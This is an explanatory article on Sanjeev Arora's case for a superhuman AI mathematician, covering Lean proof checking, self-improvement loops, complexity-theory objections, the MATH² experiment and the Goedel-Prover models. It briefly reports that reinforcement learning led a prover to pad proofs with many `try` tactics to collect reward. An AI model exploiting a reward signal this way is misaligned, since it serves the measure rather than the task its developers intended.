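# Sanjeev Arora on AI for mathematics and automated theorem proving

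## Arora's case for a superhuman AI mathematician

Sanjeev Arora is a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton University who argues that AI systems can eventually prove more mathematics than people have. He became known for his work in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve different problems, and won the ACM Prize in Computing in 2011. In 2023 he became founding director of Princeton Language and Intelligence, a university unit that studies large AI models and their uses.

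Arora made the case for a superhuman AI mathematician in September 2025, in a short talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting of prizewinners in mathematics and computing with young researchers. According to Skuse's report on the Forum's blog, *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, Arora thinks the way to build one is to take people out of the loop completely.

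### Formal proof, Lean and learning from checked answers

A machine can check a proof, provided someone has written the proof in the right form. Most published proofs are informal: they are prose, they skip steps, and another mathematician has to judge them. A formal proof spells out every step in a language with fixed rules. Lean is an open-source language and program for writing and checking such proofs. A complete theorem in Lean can fit on one line:

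`theorem add_zero_right (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

The part in brackets introduces a natural number n. The statement follows the next colon, and the proof follows the `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which tells Lean to compute both sides and confirm that they agree. The same proof fails for `0 + n = n`, which is also true, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number. Lean requires a proof by induction for this version, even though the statement seems obvious.

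Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean website. De Moura, Kong and colleagues (2015) explained in *The Lean Theorem Prover (System Description)* that the system relies on a small trusted kernel, the only part that must be correct for its verdicts to be correct. A user can therefore accept a proof from an unreliable author, human or machine, once the kernel has checked it. Arora's group works on Goedel-Prover, a language model that writes proofs in Lean. Harris (2025) mistakenly wrote in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* that Arora was developing Lean itself at Princeton.

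The other ingredient is reinforcement learning, which means training a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Arora's example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. *Parrots No More* (Balsinde, 2025), a summary of a lecture Arora gave that May, describes the method. The developers start with a large bank of questions of varying difficulty. The model attempts each question several times, an automatic grader marks the attempts, and the developers train the model further on the correct ones. Then they repeat the cycle.

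The varying difficulty matters because the loop can reach hard problems only by way of slightly easier ones. If a model solves a problem with probability p on a single try, the chance of at least one success in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 tries, that chance is about 63% if p is one in a thousand. If p is one in a billion, it is about one in a million, so the model almost certainly has no successful attempt to learn from.

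Skuse wrote that a smaller language model graded AlphaProof's answers. This looks like a mix-up. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, so Lean can grade them, but Arora said in May that the usual grader in such loops is a small language model. The difference matters a lot for his argument, because a language model can accept a wrong proof, while Lean would do so only if its kernel had a bug. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving four of the six problems.

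### The argument

Arora did not present his case as a numbered proof, but it comes down to four premises.

1. The known limits on computation and proof do not rule out an AI that is better at mathematics than people are.
2. Computers can check proofs without human help.
3. AI can supply its own questions.
4. Training on checked answers gives a model abilities that go beyond the human-written data it started from.

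If all four hold, a model can pose a question, attempt it many times, check the attempts with Lean, learn from the good ones and start again without waiting for a person. Speed is a large part of the reason for removing people from the process. In the May lecture, Arora cited the "bitter lesson" of the AI researcher Richard Sutton, that general methods which use ever more computation work best in the long run, and added that training methods that involve humans tend to scale badly.

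Checking without people is the most secure of the four, but somebody still has to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. Arora conceded in Heidelberg that this was mostly human work at the time, though he expected AI to take it over "very soon", as Mols (2025) reported in *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*. By July 2026 the Lean project's news page listed AI help with formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, and a 1.2-million-line proof, made with a human in the loop, that a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances is false. AI was doing more of the translation, but people were still involved. Lean also checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what the mathematician had in mind.

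Arora gave less support in Heidelberg for his claim that AI can write very good questions. He spoke of "increasing evidence" for it and said that Lean keeps the AI from going off track. Lean can keep a model from accepting false statements, but it doesn't test whether a question is interesting. At a panel the next day, which Skuse covered in *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?*, Arora went further, saying his guess was that AI will be good at making conjectures, which he called "the creative part" of mathematics. His own group's experiment with AI-written questions offers firmer evidence.

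### What would count as superhuman?

Arora asked his audience to picture the set of all possible theorems, of which people have proved only a part. In Mols's report, a superhuman AI mathematician is "one that can prove more theorems than humans have". Skuse's report defines it differently, as an AI that proves theorems that are "strictly more than the set of theorems humans have proven".

Let H be the set of theorems people have proved and A the set the AI has proved. If we simply count theorems, the first wording only requires A to be larger than H. A ten-line program can meet that requirement by printing 1+1=2, 1+2=3, 1+3=4 and so on, each with a one-line Lean proof, even though nobody wanted to know any of these results.

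Read as a statement about sets, the second wording requires A to contain all of H and something more. This is far harder, because a system that settled a hundred famous open problems would still fail if it could not reprove one known lemma. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with Arora's remark that the AI need not be perfect and "just has to be better than humans". Yet if copying is allowed, a system could easily pass even this test by translating every published proof into Lean and adding one new arithmetic sum.

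Arora probably means something between the two, an AI that proves more of the theorems mathematicians care about without being given the proofs. That is a sensible target, but it again requires people to judge which theorems matter, because a proof checker can't.

### Gödel, Church and Turing

In the abstract of his talk *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, Arora identified two beliefs behind scepticism about the idea. One is that human-made training data limits AI. The other is that results such as Gödel's theorem and NP-completeness are insurmountable barriers.

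Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and inference rules precise enough for a machine to check whether a sequence of formulas is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement. According to the first theorem, any consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). According to the second, such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

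Both theorems apply whether a person or a program is using the system. The famous example is the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Neither a person nor a program can prove or disprove it from the accepted axioms of mathematics, but either can adopt a new axiom.

Some philosophers have used Gödel's work to argue that minds surpass machines. For each system T, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove this sentence". These philosophers argue that people can see that G is true, while a machine limited to T cannot prove it. But people see that G is true only if they take T to be consistent. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the proof of the second theorem involves proving, inside T itself, that if T is consistent then G holds. So the machine can prove this conditional too. People are also confident that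 T is consistent, but they have not proved that in T either.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed between 1935 and 1937 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. No person has such a method either. But a program can eventually find a proof of any provable statement by listing every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a valid proof. The search runs forever only if the statement has no proof. Given unlimited time, this mindless program would prove everything people have ever proved from the same axioms, and much else, so it would satisfy even the stricter definition of a superhuman mathematician.

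Searching for a proof by trying every possible string would take too long. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100, and an interesting formal proof is much longer than 100 symbols.

### P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are equal is an open problem, and most researchers believe they are not.

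Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, the textbook that Arora wrote with Boaz Barak, apply this to mathematics itself. Fix a formal system and consider the set

THEOREMS = {(φ, 1ⁿ) : φ has a formal proof of length at most n}.

Here φ is a statement, and 1ⁿ is a string of n ones, which makes the input at least as long as the longest proof allowed. The proof is the certificate, and a computer can check it in time polynomial in its length, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. This is because "this logical formula has a solution" is itself a mathematical statement, with a short proof whenever it is true, and deciding whether such formulas have solutions is already NP-complete.

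In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel wrote that a fast enough method would let machines replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions. Arora and Barak wrote in their textbook that if P equals NP, and the algorithm is efficient, "mathematicians could be replaced by efficient theorem-discovering programs". Almost nobody believes that P equals NP, but Arora now expects something similar without it. The program he described in his Heidelberg talk only has to find more proofs than people do, rather than every proof of reasonable length, as in the textbook.

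The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2017) points out in his survey *P ?= NP* that if P and NP differ, the difference would constrain all classical digital computation and plausibly human brains too. He adds that to outdo people, machines would only need imperfect rules of thumb that are better than ours.

The limit is also about the worst case. If P and NP differ, NP-completeness means that no fast algorithm gives the exact answer on every input, but most uses do not need one. The textbook's example is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities. The exact problem is NP-complete even for points on a flat map, and for arbitrary distances even a rough answer is hard to find. But for points on a map, Arora found a polynomial-time algorithm in the 1990s that gets within 1%, or any other margin you choose, of the best tour.

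Aaronson is more cautious about this part of the reply. Cryptography depends on problems whose typical cases are hard, and he suspects that search problems seem easier to us than they are because we never attempt the ones we know to be hopeless. Nobody knows whether proving the theorems mathematicians most want is more like finding a route between cities on a map or breaking an encrypted message. We can say only that human brains have found proofs of many hard theorems, so a good enough heuristic can handle at least that much of mathematics.

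I find no hole in Arora's reply as far as it goes.

This argument only removes an objection, though. Anyone could have made its two main points, that the limits apply to people too and that NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, in the early 1970s, when Stephen Cook posed the P versus NP problem. Yet no program of that time came near the ability of a professional mathematician. The absence of a known barrier does not show that anyone will reach the goal, so Arora's case depends on the other three premises.

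### The parrot objection

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model that stitches together text from its training data without understanding it. The corresponding objection in mathematics is that a model trained on human proofs can only rearrange them.

Arora's first answer was a counting argument from Arora (2023), *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, a talk he gave two years before Heidelberg. He and his co-authors took a list of language skills from Wikipedia, such as metaphor, picked k of them and a topic at random, and asked a model for a short text on the topic that used all k skills. The number of combinations grows rapidly with k. A list of 1,000 skills, for example, gives about 8 trillion ways to choose five, before counting topics. Arora assumed a training set of about 10 trillion words, which would hold some 200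 billion passages of 50 words. Most combinations could not have appeared in it, yet GPT-4 handled five skills a good fraction of the time.

That is a good argument against copying. It is a weaker one against rearranging, because every skill on the list came from human writing.

By 2025 Arora had shifted his emphasis to how developers train models. They first train a model to predict the next word, then train it on high-quality questions and answers, and then use reinforcement learning. AI systems write a growing part of the data. In one experiment that Balsinde describes, researchers had GPT-4o list skills involved in following instructions, then write a question and answer for random pairs of those skills. After training on just 4,000 of these examples, a model based on Llama 3 performed at a level comparable to frontier models. Machine-written data can evidently be better than human data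 for some purposes. But GPT-4o was the stronger model, so the experiment does not show that a model can surpass the one that wrote its training data.

The loop with a checker is a better answer to the objection that models are parrots. When a model finds a correct proof that no person wrote and Lean confirms it, that proof becomes part of the training set. Arora points out that training a model on its own output helps, even on questions and topics absent from the training, whereas it should achieve nothing if models were parrots. At the time of the talk, his main evidence was Olympiad problems, which gifted teenagers can solve. These results are evidence that a model can go beyond its examples, but provide little evidence that it can surpass humans.

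### Hurdles he has named

Arora warned in May 2025 that researchers had noticed more hallucination (confident falsehoods) in reasoning models trained with self-improvement loops, and that it was unclear whether the problem was inherent. Hallucination only wastes attempts when a model writes proofs in Lean, but it is much more serious for proofs in prose.

Arora's tone had changed a little by March 2026, when he gave the Ding Shum Lecture at Harvard. He had titled his Heidelberg talk as a question about whether there will be a superhuman AI mathematician, but he called this one *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* (Arora, 2026). In the abstract, he treats self-improvement as a "hypothesis" to examine and lists synthetic data, reinforcement learning and formal verification among its possible mechanisms. He offers his group's recent provers as evidence that self-improvement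 is feasible, and writes that the same work highlights "important hurdles and open questions". One of them is a model's tendency to settle into a bad line of reasoning and stay there, which he calls a cognitive well.

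## Can AI write its own hard questions? The MATH² experiment

A model in a self-improvement loop needs a steady supply of questions that are slightly too hard for it, and Arora's third premise is that AI can write them. He and ten co-authors tried something close to this with school mathematics in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (Shah, Yu and colleagues, 2024). They had language models write exam-style questions, which people then sorted and repaired, and published 210 of them as a test called MATH². They wanted a harder test rather than training data, but the work is also an early trial of Arora's premise. The scores are out of date because the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, but the division of labour between models and people is still informative.

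### Naming skills and pairing them

The new questions grew out of an older test called MATH, a set of competition-style questions in seven areas such as geometry and number theory. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) first asked GPT-4 to list the skills these questions require, in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, a paper with Arora as last author. GPT-4 labelled 7,500 MATH questions and produced about 5,000 skill names, many of them too specific to be very useful. For example, it gave the label `understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation` to a question that asks for the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle whose area equals its perimeter. The researchers then had GPT-4 merge similar names into 117 broader skills, and this label became `understanding_of_triangles`. Shah and colleagues count 114 skills in the list they used.

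To test the labels, Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the skill each new question needed, then gave it solved examples with the same label. GPT-4 scored 53.9% on MATH this way, compared with 50.3% when the examples came from the same broad topic, such as algebra, and 42.2% with a standard set of examples. Matching the topic accounted for most of the gain, and the finer labels added 3.6 points.

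Shah and colleagues asked for questions that combine two of these skills. The 114 skills make 6,441 pairs, so a short list gives many combinations, as in Arora's counting argument about language skills. School questions mostly stay within one area, so a question that needs both perimeters and prime numbers is likely to be unfamiliar to both models and people. The pairs were not completely random, because one skill always came from algebra or pre-algebra.

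### From a pair of skills to a question

The models that wrote the questions were versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. For each pair of skills, a model went through five steps.

1. It checks that the two skills are different enough, and drops the pair if they are not.
2. It writes a question that needs both skills, with a short solution. The prompt includes two sample conversations in which a person criticises a question and an AI improves it.
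3. It tries to solve the question while looking for faults, such as missing information, contradictions or too much calculation. It does not see the names of the skills at this point.
4. It judges the question against seven criteria, including a single exact answer and real use of both skills. It does this four times, and the majority decides.
5. It solves the question again four times and takes a majority vote on the answer. If all four answers differ, the question goes in the bin.

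The attempt in step 3 is meant to expose flaws that are hard to see from the question alone. Step 5 starts afresh because, in step 2, models often made up solutions to questions that had none. They still did so occasionally in step 5. One model had to solve x⁴ − x² − 12 = 0 with x = sin θ. The only real solutions are x = 2 and x = −2, but a sine is always between −1 and 1, so no θ works. The model argued that 1 and −1 were the closest possible values and solved the problem for those instead.

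Some of the questions are quite good. One asks for the smallest positive integer k such that k³ − k is divisible by both 9 and 10, and the digits of k add up to a prime number. The human team had not seen a question like it before.

The solution starts by factoring k³ − k as (k − 1) × k × (k + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers. Exactly one of them is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 9 only if that number is a multiple of 9. So k must leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. A number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 9, so the digit sum must be 1, 8, 9, 10, 17, 18, 19 and so on. The first prime in that list is 17. The smallest number whose digits add up to at least 17 is 89, and its product is also divisible by 10, because 88 × 89 × 90 is a multiple of 90. The answer is 89.

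The question is attractive because its two conditions look unrelated until remainders on division by 9 connect them. It is not very deep, though, and a short program could find the answer by trying every number up to 89.

### What people had to do

Graduate students in computer science judged 813 of the questions this process produced and accepted 210, about a quarter. They rejected the rest as wrong or too easy. They edited 130 of the accepted questions (61.9%) and left the other 80 unchanged.

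The 61.9% figure overstates the problem for Arora's loop, because it counts edits to solutions as well as to questions. People changed 97 solutions but only 59 questions. In his loop, the model needs to write a good question, and a checker such as Lean would catch a wrong solution. Some rejected questions would also have been useful for training, since the loop needs easy questions as well as hard ones.

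But editing the questions made a big difference. One original question asked for the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a model can approach by calculating the number, 116,161, and factoring it. An annotator changed this to the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number is too big to work out by hand, but because the exponent is odd, it is divisible by 23 + 17 = 40, so 2 and 5 are both divisors. Since 3 is not, the answer is 7.

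GPT-4 Turbo solved 30% of the questions that people had edited, 58% of those they had left unedited, and 50% of the questions at MATH's hardest level. All four models that Shah and colleagues compared in this way scored lower on the edited questions than on MATH's hardest level, but three scored higher on the unedited ones. The unedited questions, which had also passed review by a human judge, were still harder than MATH as a whole.

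The models were poor at evaluating their own questions. In an example illustrating the five steps, GPT-4 Turbo defined a sequence by aₙ = (n³ + 2n² + n)/(n² + 1) and asked for the units digit of the product of the first 2,023 terms. The second term is 18/5, so not all the terms are whole numbers, and the model's argument about a repeating pattern of last digits fails. At step 4 the model approved the question anyway and praised it for having a single, exact answer.

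The researchers also tested the questions' quality by using them as worked examples. Before each MATH question, they showed a model up to four solved MATH² questions that shared a skill with it. Llama-3.1-70B scored 60.2%, up from 53.0% with a standard set of examples, and Mixtral-8×7B rose from 27.1% to 31.0%. GPT-4o scored 77.3%, slightly below the 77.8% it got with the older skill-based method, which takes its examples from MATH itself. Llama's gain may only mean that the standard examples had held it back, since it scored 62.1% with no examples at all on a slightly larger set of MATH questions.

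### The squared score

Shah and colleagues noticed that a model's score on MATH² was usually close to the square of its score on MATH. They offered a simple explanation. Suppose a model applies skill i correctly with probability sᵢ. If a typical MATH question depends on one skill, the model's score on MATH, X, is roughly the average of the sᵢ. A MATH² question needs two skills, i and j. If success with one is independent of success with the other, the model solves the question with probability sᵢ × sⱼ. If the two skills are also picked independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the score on MATH², Y, is

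Y ≈ average(sᵢ) × average(sⱼ) = X².

By the same reasoning, a model that scores X on single-skill questions should score about Xᵏ on questions that combine k skills. This would widen the gaps between models. With four skills, models that score 90% and 80% on single skills would score about 66% and 41%.

| Model | Score on MATH | Squared | Score on MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
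| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 62.1% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct | 27.2% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% |

The first three rows fit very well. With 210 questions, the standard error on a score near 50% is about 3.4 points, so even Claude's 6-point shortfall could be due to chance. The DeepSeek model's 10-point excess is harder to attribute to chance. Shah and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning used to train newer reasoning models helps them combine skills.

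They also take the pattern as a sign that their questions require two distinct skills. I don't think it is strong enough evidence for that. If the explanation were right, edited and unedited questions should give similar scores, because both combine two skills. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rule predicts 52%, but the model scored 30% on the edited questions and 58% on the rest. The rule fits the whole set closely partly because these two groups are averaged together, and that average depends on how many questions people chose to edit and how hard they made them.

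The rule also fits less well in a fairer comparison. Some skills appear more often in MATH² than in MATH, so the researchers built a subset of MATH with a similar mix of skills. GPT-4o scored 80.2% on this subset, which predicts 64.3% on MATH², but its actual score was 60.3%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the predicted score was 56.6% and the actual score was 49.5%. The rule overestimates the scores of all five models in this comparison.

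*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that multiplying the success rates assumes the model is as good at each part inside the combined problem as it is at that part alone, and that success on one part is independent of success on the other. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* by chaining pairs of grade-school questions so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Most models did worse than multiplication predicts, and small, cheap models fell furthest short. Some were distracted by the extra question and got the first one wrong. Others solved the first but got the second wrong, even though they could usually solve such a question by itself.

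Newer models still have this problem. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, after apparent grading errors were removed, models could solve the steps but not the whole problem in 24–37% of problem families, depending on the model.

A simpler explanation of the squared score is that MATH² is a harder test of the same kind. On a harder test, strong models usually lose a little of their score and weak models lose most of it, which gives a curve much like a square. The squaring rule is still a useful summary. Two small models in a later paper from Arora's group scored 21.9% and 34.8% on MATH², and the rule predicts 19.4% and 31.1%. But they were tested on the same 210 questions, so their scores can't show which explanation is right.

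### Taking people out

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, removed more of the human work. It used GPT-4o-mini as a teacher for smaller models. The teacher identifies which skills a student lacks, writes new questions that need them, and keeps a question if at least two of the teacher's own answers to it agree, so nobody selects the questions by hand. Training on these questions raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct across several tests from 30.5% to 37.2%.

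However, the same student reached 36.5% when the researchers gave it existing questions on its missing skills, but only 33.0% with machine-written questions that did not target those skills. Targeting the student's weaknesses mattered more than writing new questions. The teacher was also stronger than the student, so this is not yet a model improving itself.

*SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the chip company AMD, automated the whole process. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 23,437 questions and solved each one twice. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers agreed and a weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B, got it wrong. They also removed duplicates and anything too similar to text on the web, which left 8,842 questions. No person had checked these questions, but training Qwen2.5-32B on 500 of them gave an average of 69.1% on four tests, almost as high as the 70.3% from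 training on 500 questions from a collection of real-world problems.

The difficulty filter will tend to collect questions with wrong answers. If DeepSeek-R1 makes the same mistake twice, a correct answer from the weaker model counts as a failure, and the question stays in as "hard". Agreement between a model's answers is a much weaker test of correctness than a formal proof.

The idea of combining skills is also still in use. *Agentic Proposing* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds problems from reusable skills. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 91.6% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition.

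### Exam questions and research questions

These results make Arora's premise fairly convincing for practice questions. MATH² needed people to select and repair its questions, but later systems produced useful training material without that help. Research questions are different because a good one has no known answer, and finding the answer should teach mathematicians something.

In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) used language models to write problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One model proposed problems and another criticised them until they passed, which produced 665. New problems seem easier to generate than exciting ones. Chen and Jiang write that many of the problems were unknown to experts and had research value, but they also call them "not so exciting" and say that none resembled the Poincaré conjecture,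 a simple question about three-dimensional shapes that took about a century to answer.

Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist who sat on the Heidelberg panel with Arora, has a stricter standard that he calls the Birch test. Skuse reports that, to pass, an AI must produce a conjecture without human influence, people must be able to interpret it, and it must be interesting enough that mathematicians want to work on it. He said in September 2025 that nothing had passed. A DeepMind result about knots came close, but in his view it failed the last condition because the researchers could prove it. His own work on elliptic curves, a family of curves important in number theory, failed the first condition because people had to choose the algorithm.

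Doubts about AI's judgement remained a year later. Cai Yunfeng, who works on applied mathematics and AI in Beijing, told Beijing Daily (北京日报, *人工智能批量解题?*, 2026) that AI can try out conjectures but may not be able to tell which problems are worth studying. Arora's guess that AI will be good at conjectures may well be right, but success at writing exam questions is little evidence for it.

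## Goedel-Prover: training a model on computer-checked proofs

The Goedel-Prover models are the most direct test of the loop in Arora's argument. A language model writes proofs in Lean, Lean checks them, and the researchers train the model on the proofs that pass. Chi Jin, a machine-learning researcher at Princeton, is the last author of both Goedel-Prover papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher in charge, and Arora is a senior co-author. Arora and Liam Fowl share the last-author position on the paper on a later system, Goedel-Architect.

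### Translating problems into Lean

A prover needs statements to train on, and in early 2025 too few existed in Lean. The Lean Workbook, a public collection, held 140,000 statements, but open provers had found proofs for only 15,700. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) created many more statements by translating about 928,000 problems, mostly school exercises and competition questions, from ordinary prose into Lean. They trained two models to do the translation, one on translations in the Lean Workbook and the other on 170,000 translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

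Each model translated every problem eight times. Lean checked that each translation was valid code, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked four times whether it matched the original problem. The researchers dropped translations that got fewer than two of the four votes, then randomly kept one per model for each problem. This left 760,000 problems with two translations and 123,000 with one, for a total of 1.64 million statements.

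The choice of translation can make a big difference. In one problem, f(x) = 2^|x| + 3x² + ax + 1 is an even function, meaning that f(−x) = f(x), and the task is to prove that a = 0. The finished prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with one translation and in none of 16 with the other. Lin and colleagues attribute this to style, because the second translation defines the term `IsEven` before using it. But as printed in the paper, that translation also uses a in the formula for f before introducing a as a real number. Lean may treat these as two unrelated numbers, in which case the theorem would be that every real number is 0, which no prover could prove.

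The paper's other example has a similar flaw. The task is to prove that if log₁₀ x is negative, x lies between 0 and 1. The prover failed all 16 times on a translation that leaves out the condition that x is positive. Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so x = −1/2 is a counterexample to the translated statement. In both examples, mistranslation may explain the effect that the paper attributes to style.

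Eugene (2025), a user of the Lean community's forum, had already noted in *Goedel-Prover* that the prose version of one example looked wrong. Yong Lin, one of the lead authors, replied that it had a typo and should have read 0 < x < 1. Eugene also pointed out that the team said it had released its code, but the repository contained only testing code. Lin answered that the training was standard fine-tuning with a standard software package. That answer is reasonable for a single round of training, but another user, Amitayush Thakur, wrote that he knew of no open code for the whole loop in theorem proving.

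### Eight rounds of expert iteration

The first proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the best open prover at the time. It wrote 16 candidate proofs for each statement, and Lean checked them. The researchers kept one correct proof per statement and fine-tuned the base version of the same DeepSeek model on these proofs. The new prover then attempted all the statements again, and the researchers added its new proofs to the collection and trained the next prover from the same base model. They did this for eight rounds. Once the set of statements had reached its full size, checking one round of proofs took 10 hours on 8,000 processors.

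Researchers usually score provers by pass@N, the share of problems solved in at least one of N attempts. The main benchmark here is miniF2F, whose 244 test problems come from school mathematics and competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Goedel-Prover scored 57.6% at pass@32, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Even with 3,200 attempts per problem, the DeepSeek prover reached 54.9%.

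This is better evidence for Arora's fourth premise than his GPT-4o example, because Goedel-Prover outperformed the model that wrote its first training proofs. It found proofs for 29,700 Lean Workbook problems. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam, a hard competition for North American undergraduates, it solved only 7 of 644 with up to 512 attempts per problem (pass@512).

New statements seem to have mattered more than repeated practice on old ones. Between the fourth and sixth rounds, the set of translated statements stayed at 882,000, and the number with a proof rose only from 425,800 to 443,200. In the seventh round, the number with a proof doubled to 887,700 because the researchers added the other translator's statements, most of which were second translations of problems already in the set. On the Lean Workbook, where the statements never changed, the number of solved problems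 rose from 20,600 to 29,700 over the whole run.

The gains also did not extend to ProofNet, a set of problems from university textbooks, where Goedel-Prover scored 15.2%, slightly below DeepSeek's 16.0%. Textbook problems depend on abstract definitions, while competition problems need longer arguments about simpler objects. In the sixth round, adding proofs from Mathlib to the training data raised the ProofNet score from 13.3% to 15.6% but lowered the miniF2F score from 56.6% to 54.1%.

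### What reinforcement learning added

After the eight rounds, Lin and colleagues separately tried two further kinds of training. The first was reinforcement learning, with a reward for each proof that Lean accepted. The second was preference training, which shows the model a correct and an incorrect proof of the same statement and trains it to favour the correct one.

| Training | pass@32 | pass@3200 | Uses of `try` per proof |
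|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration only | 57.5% | 62.7% | 1.5 |
| With reinforcement learning | 60.5% | 63.1% | 5.2 |
| With preference training | 60.3% | 64.6% | 10.9 |

In Lean, a tactic is a command that carries out a step of a proof. The `try` tactic runs another tactic and continues even if it fails, so a model can string together many guesses without risking an error. The resulting proofs are still correct, but they are longer and take more time to check. A penalty on length brought the number of `try` uses back down to 1.1 per proof.

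The pass@3200 results are more worrying for Arora's argument, because at 3,200 attempts the 0.4-point gain from reinforcement learning amounts to one extra problem out of 244. The reward counts how often the model succeeds, so training can increase it by making the model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. That is useful, but a superhuman mathematician also has to solve problems that the original model would almost never solve.

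### Version 2: better statements and second drafts

Goedel-Prover-V2 came out in the summer of 2025, in sizes of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that people examined a sample of unsolved problems from existing Lean collections, such as version 1's, and found that over 80% were mistranslations of the original problems. Version 1 had left about 720,000 of its statements unproved. If the sample was typical, about 580,000 of those were mistranslated.

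Mistranslations can also make a problem too easy, and Lean gives no warning of this. Version 1 at first appeared to solve eight PutnamBench problems, but after a discussion with the benchmark's creators, the team discovered that the Lean translation of one problem was wrong. miniF2F also contains such errors. A problem from the 1981 Olympiad defines a function f step by step, and the solver must find f(4, 1981). The Lean translation requires only a proof of the rule that leads from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1), which is one step of the solution.

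So the second premise holds for proofs but not yet for statements. The team trained a better translator, but it still failed on about a quarter of 300 competition problems. It succeeded on 228, compared with 161 for a rival called Kimina-Autoformalizer.

The team also generated new statements of graded difficulty, partly from failed proofs. Suppose a proof that n² + n is always even covers even n but fails on odd n. A Lean tactic called `extract_goal` can turn the unfinished case into a separate, easier statement. Some of these extracted statements are false because the failed proof had gone wrong, so the researchers also add the negation of each one. The prover can then learn from whichever is true.

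Other statements start out as prose. If the prover has not solved a problem, the language model Qwen3-32B writes easier ones based on steps of its solution. If the prover has solved it, Qwen3-32B writes harder variants, for example by replacing x with y² or adding a term to an inequality. Models then translate the new problems, vote on whether the translations are faithful and discard trivial ones. This process starts when progress on human-written questions levels off, according to the conference version of *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

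Here AI supplies some of its own questions, as Arora's third premise requires, although they are derived from human ones. It is unclear how much these synthetic questions helped, because the team tested removing revision and model averaging, one at a time, but not the questions.

Unlike version 1, which had to write each proof in one pass, version 2 can read Lean's error messages and revise its proof, normally up to twice. Revision raised the 32-billion-parameter model's miniF2F score at pass@32 from 88.1% to 90.4%, and its PutnamBench total from 43 to 57. With revision and 184 attempts per problem, it solved 86 of the 644 PutnamBench problems.

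An attempt with two revisions can involve three full proofs, so pass@32 may mean up to 96 proofs per problem. The same model scored 90.5% with 128 fresh attempts and no revision, so on miniF2F the gain from two revisions is about the same as the gain from extra attempts. With up to five revisions and more room for text, the model averaged 92.7% at pass@32, which is at most 192 proofs per problem, while without revision it reached only 92.2% after 8,192. Removing Lean's error messages lowered the score significantly, so the model was using them.

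**Model averaging.** Late in training, the model became more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 32 tries, because its attempts had become too similar. The researchers countered this by mixing its parameters with those of the model before training. If θ₀ stands for the old parameters and θ for the new ones, the mixture is

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1.

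With α = 0.8, for example, each parameter is 20% old and 80% new. A larger share of the old model lowers pass@1, while pass@32 is highest at an intermediate mix. The loop needs varied attempts because the model can learn only from problems that at least one attempt solves.

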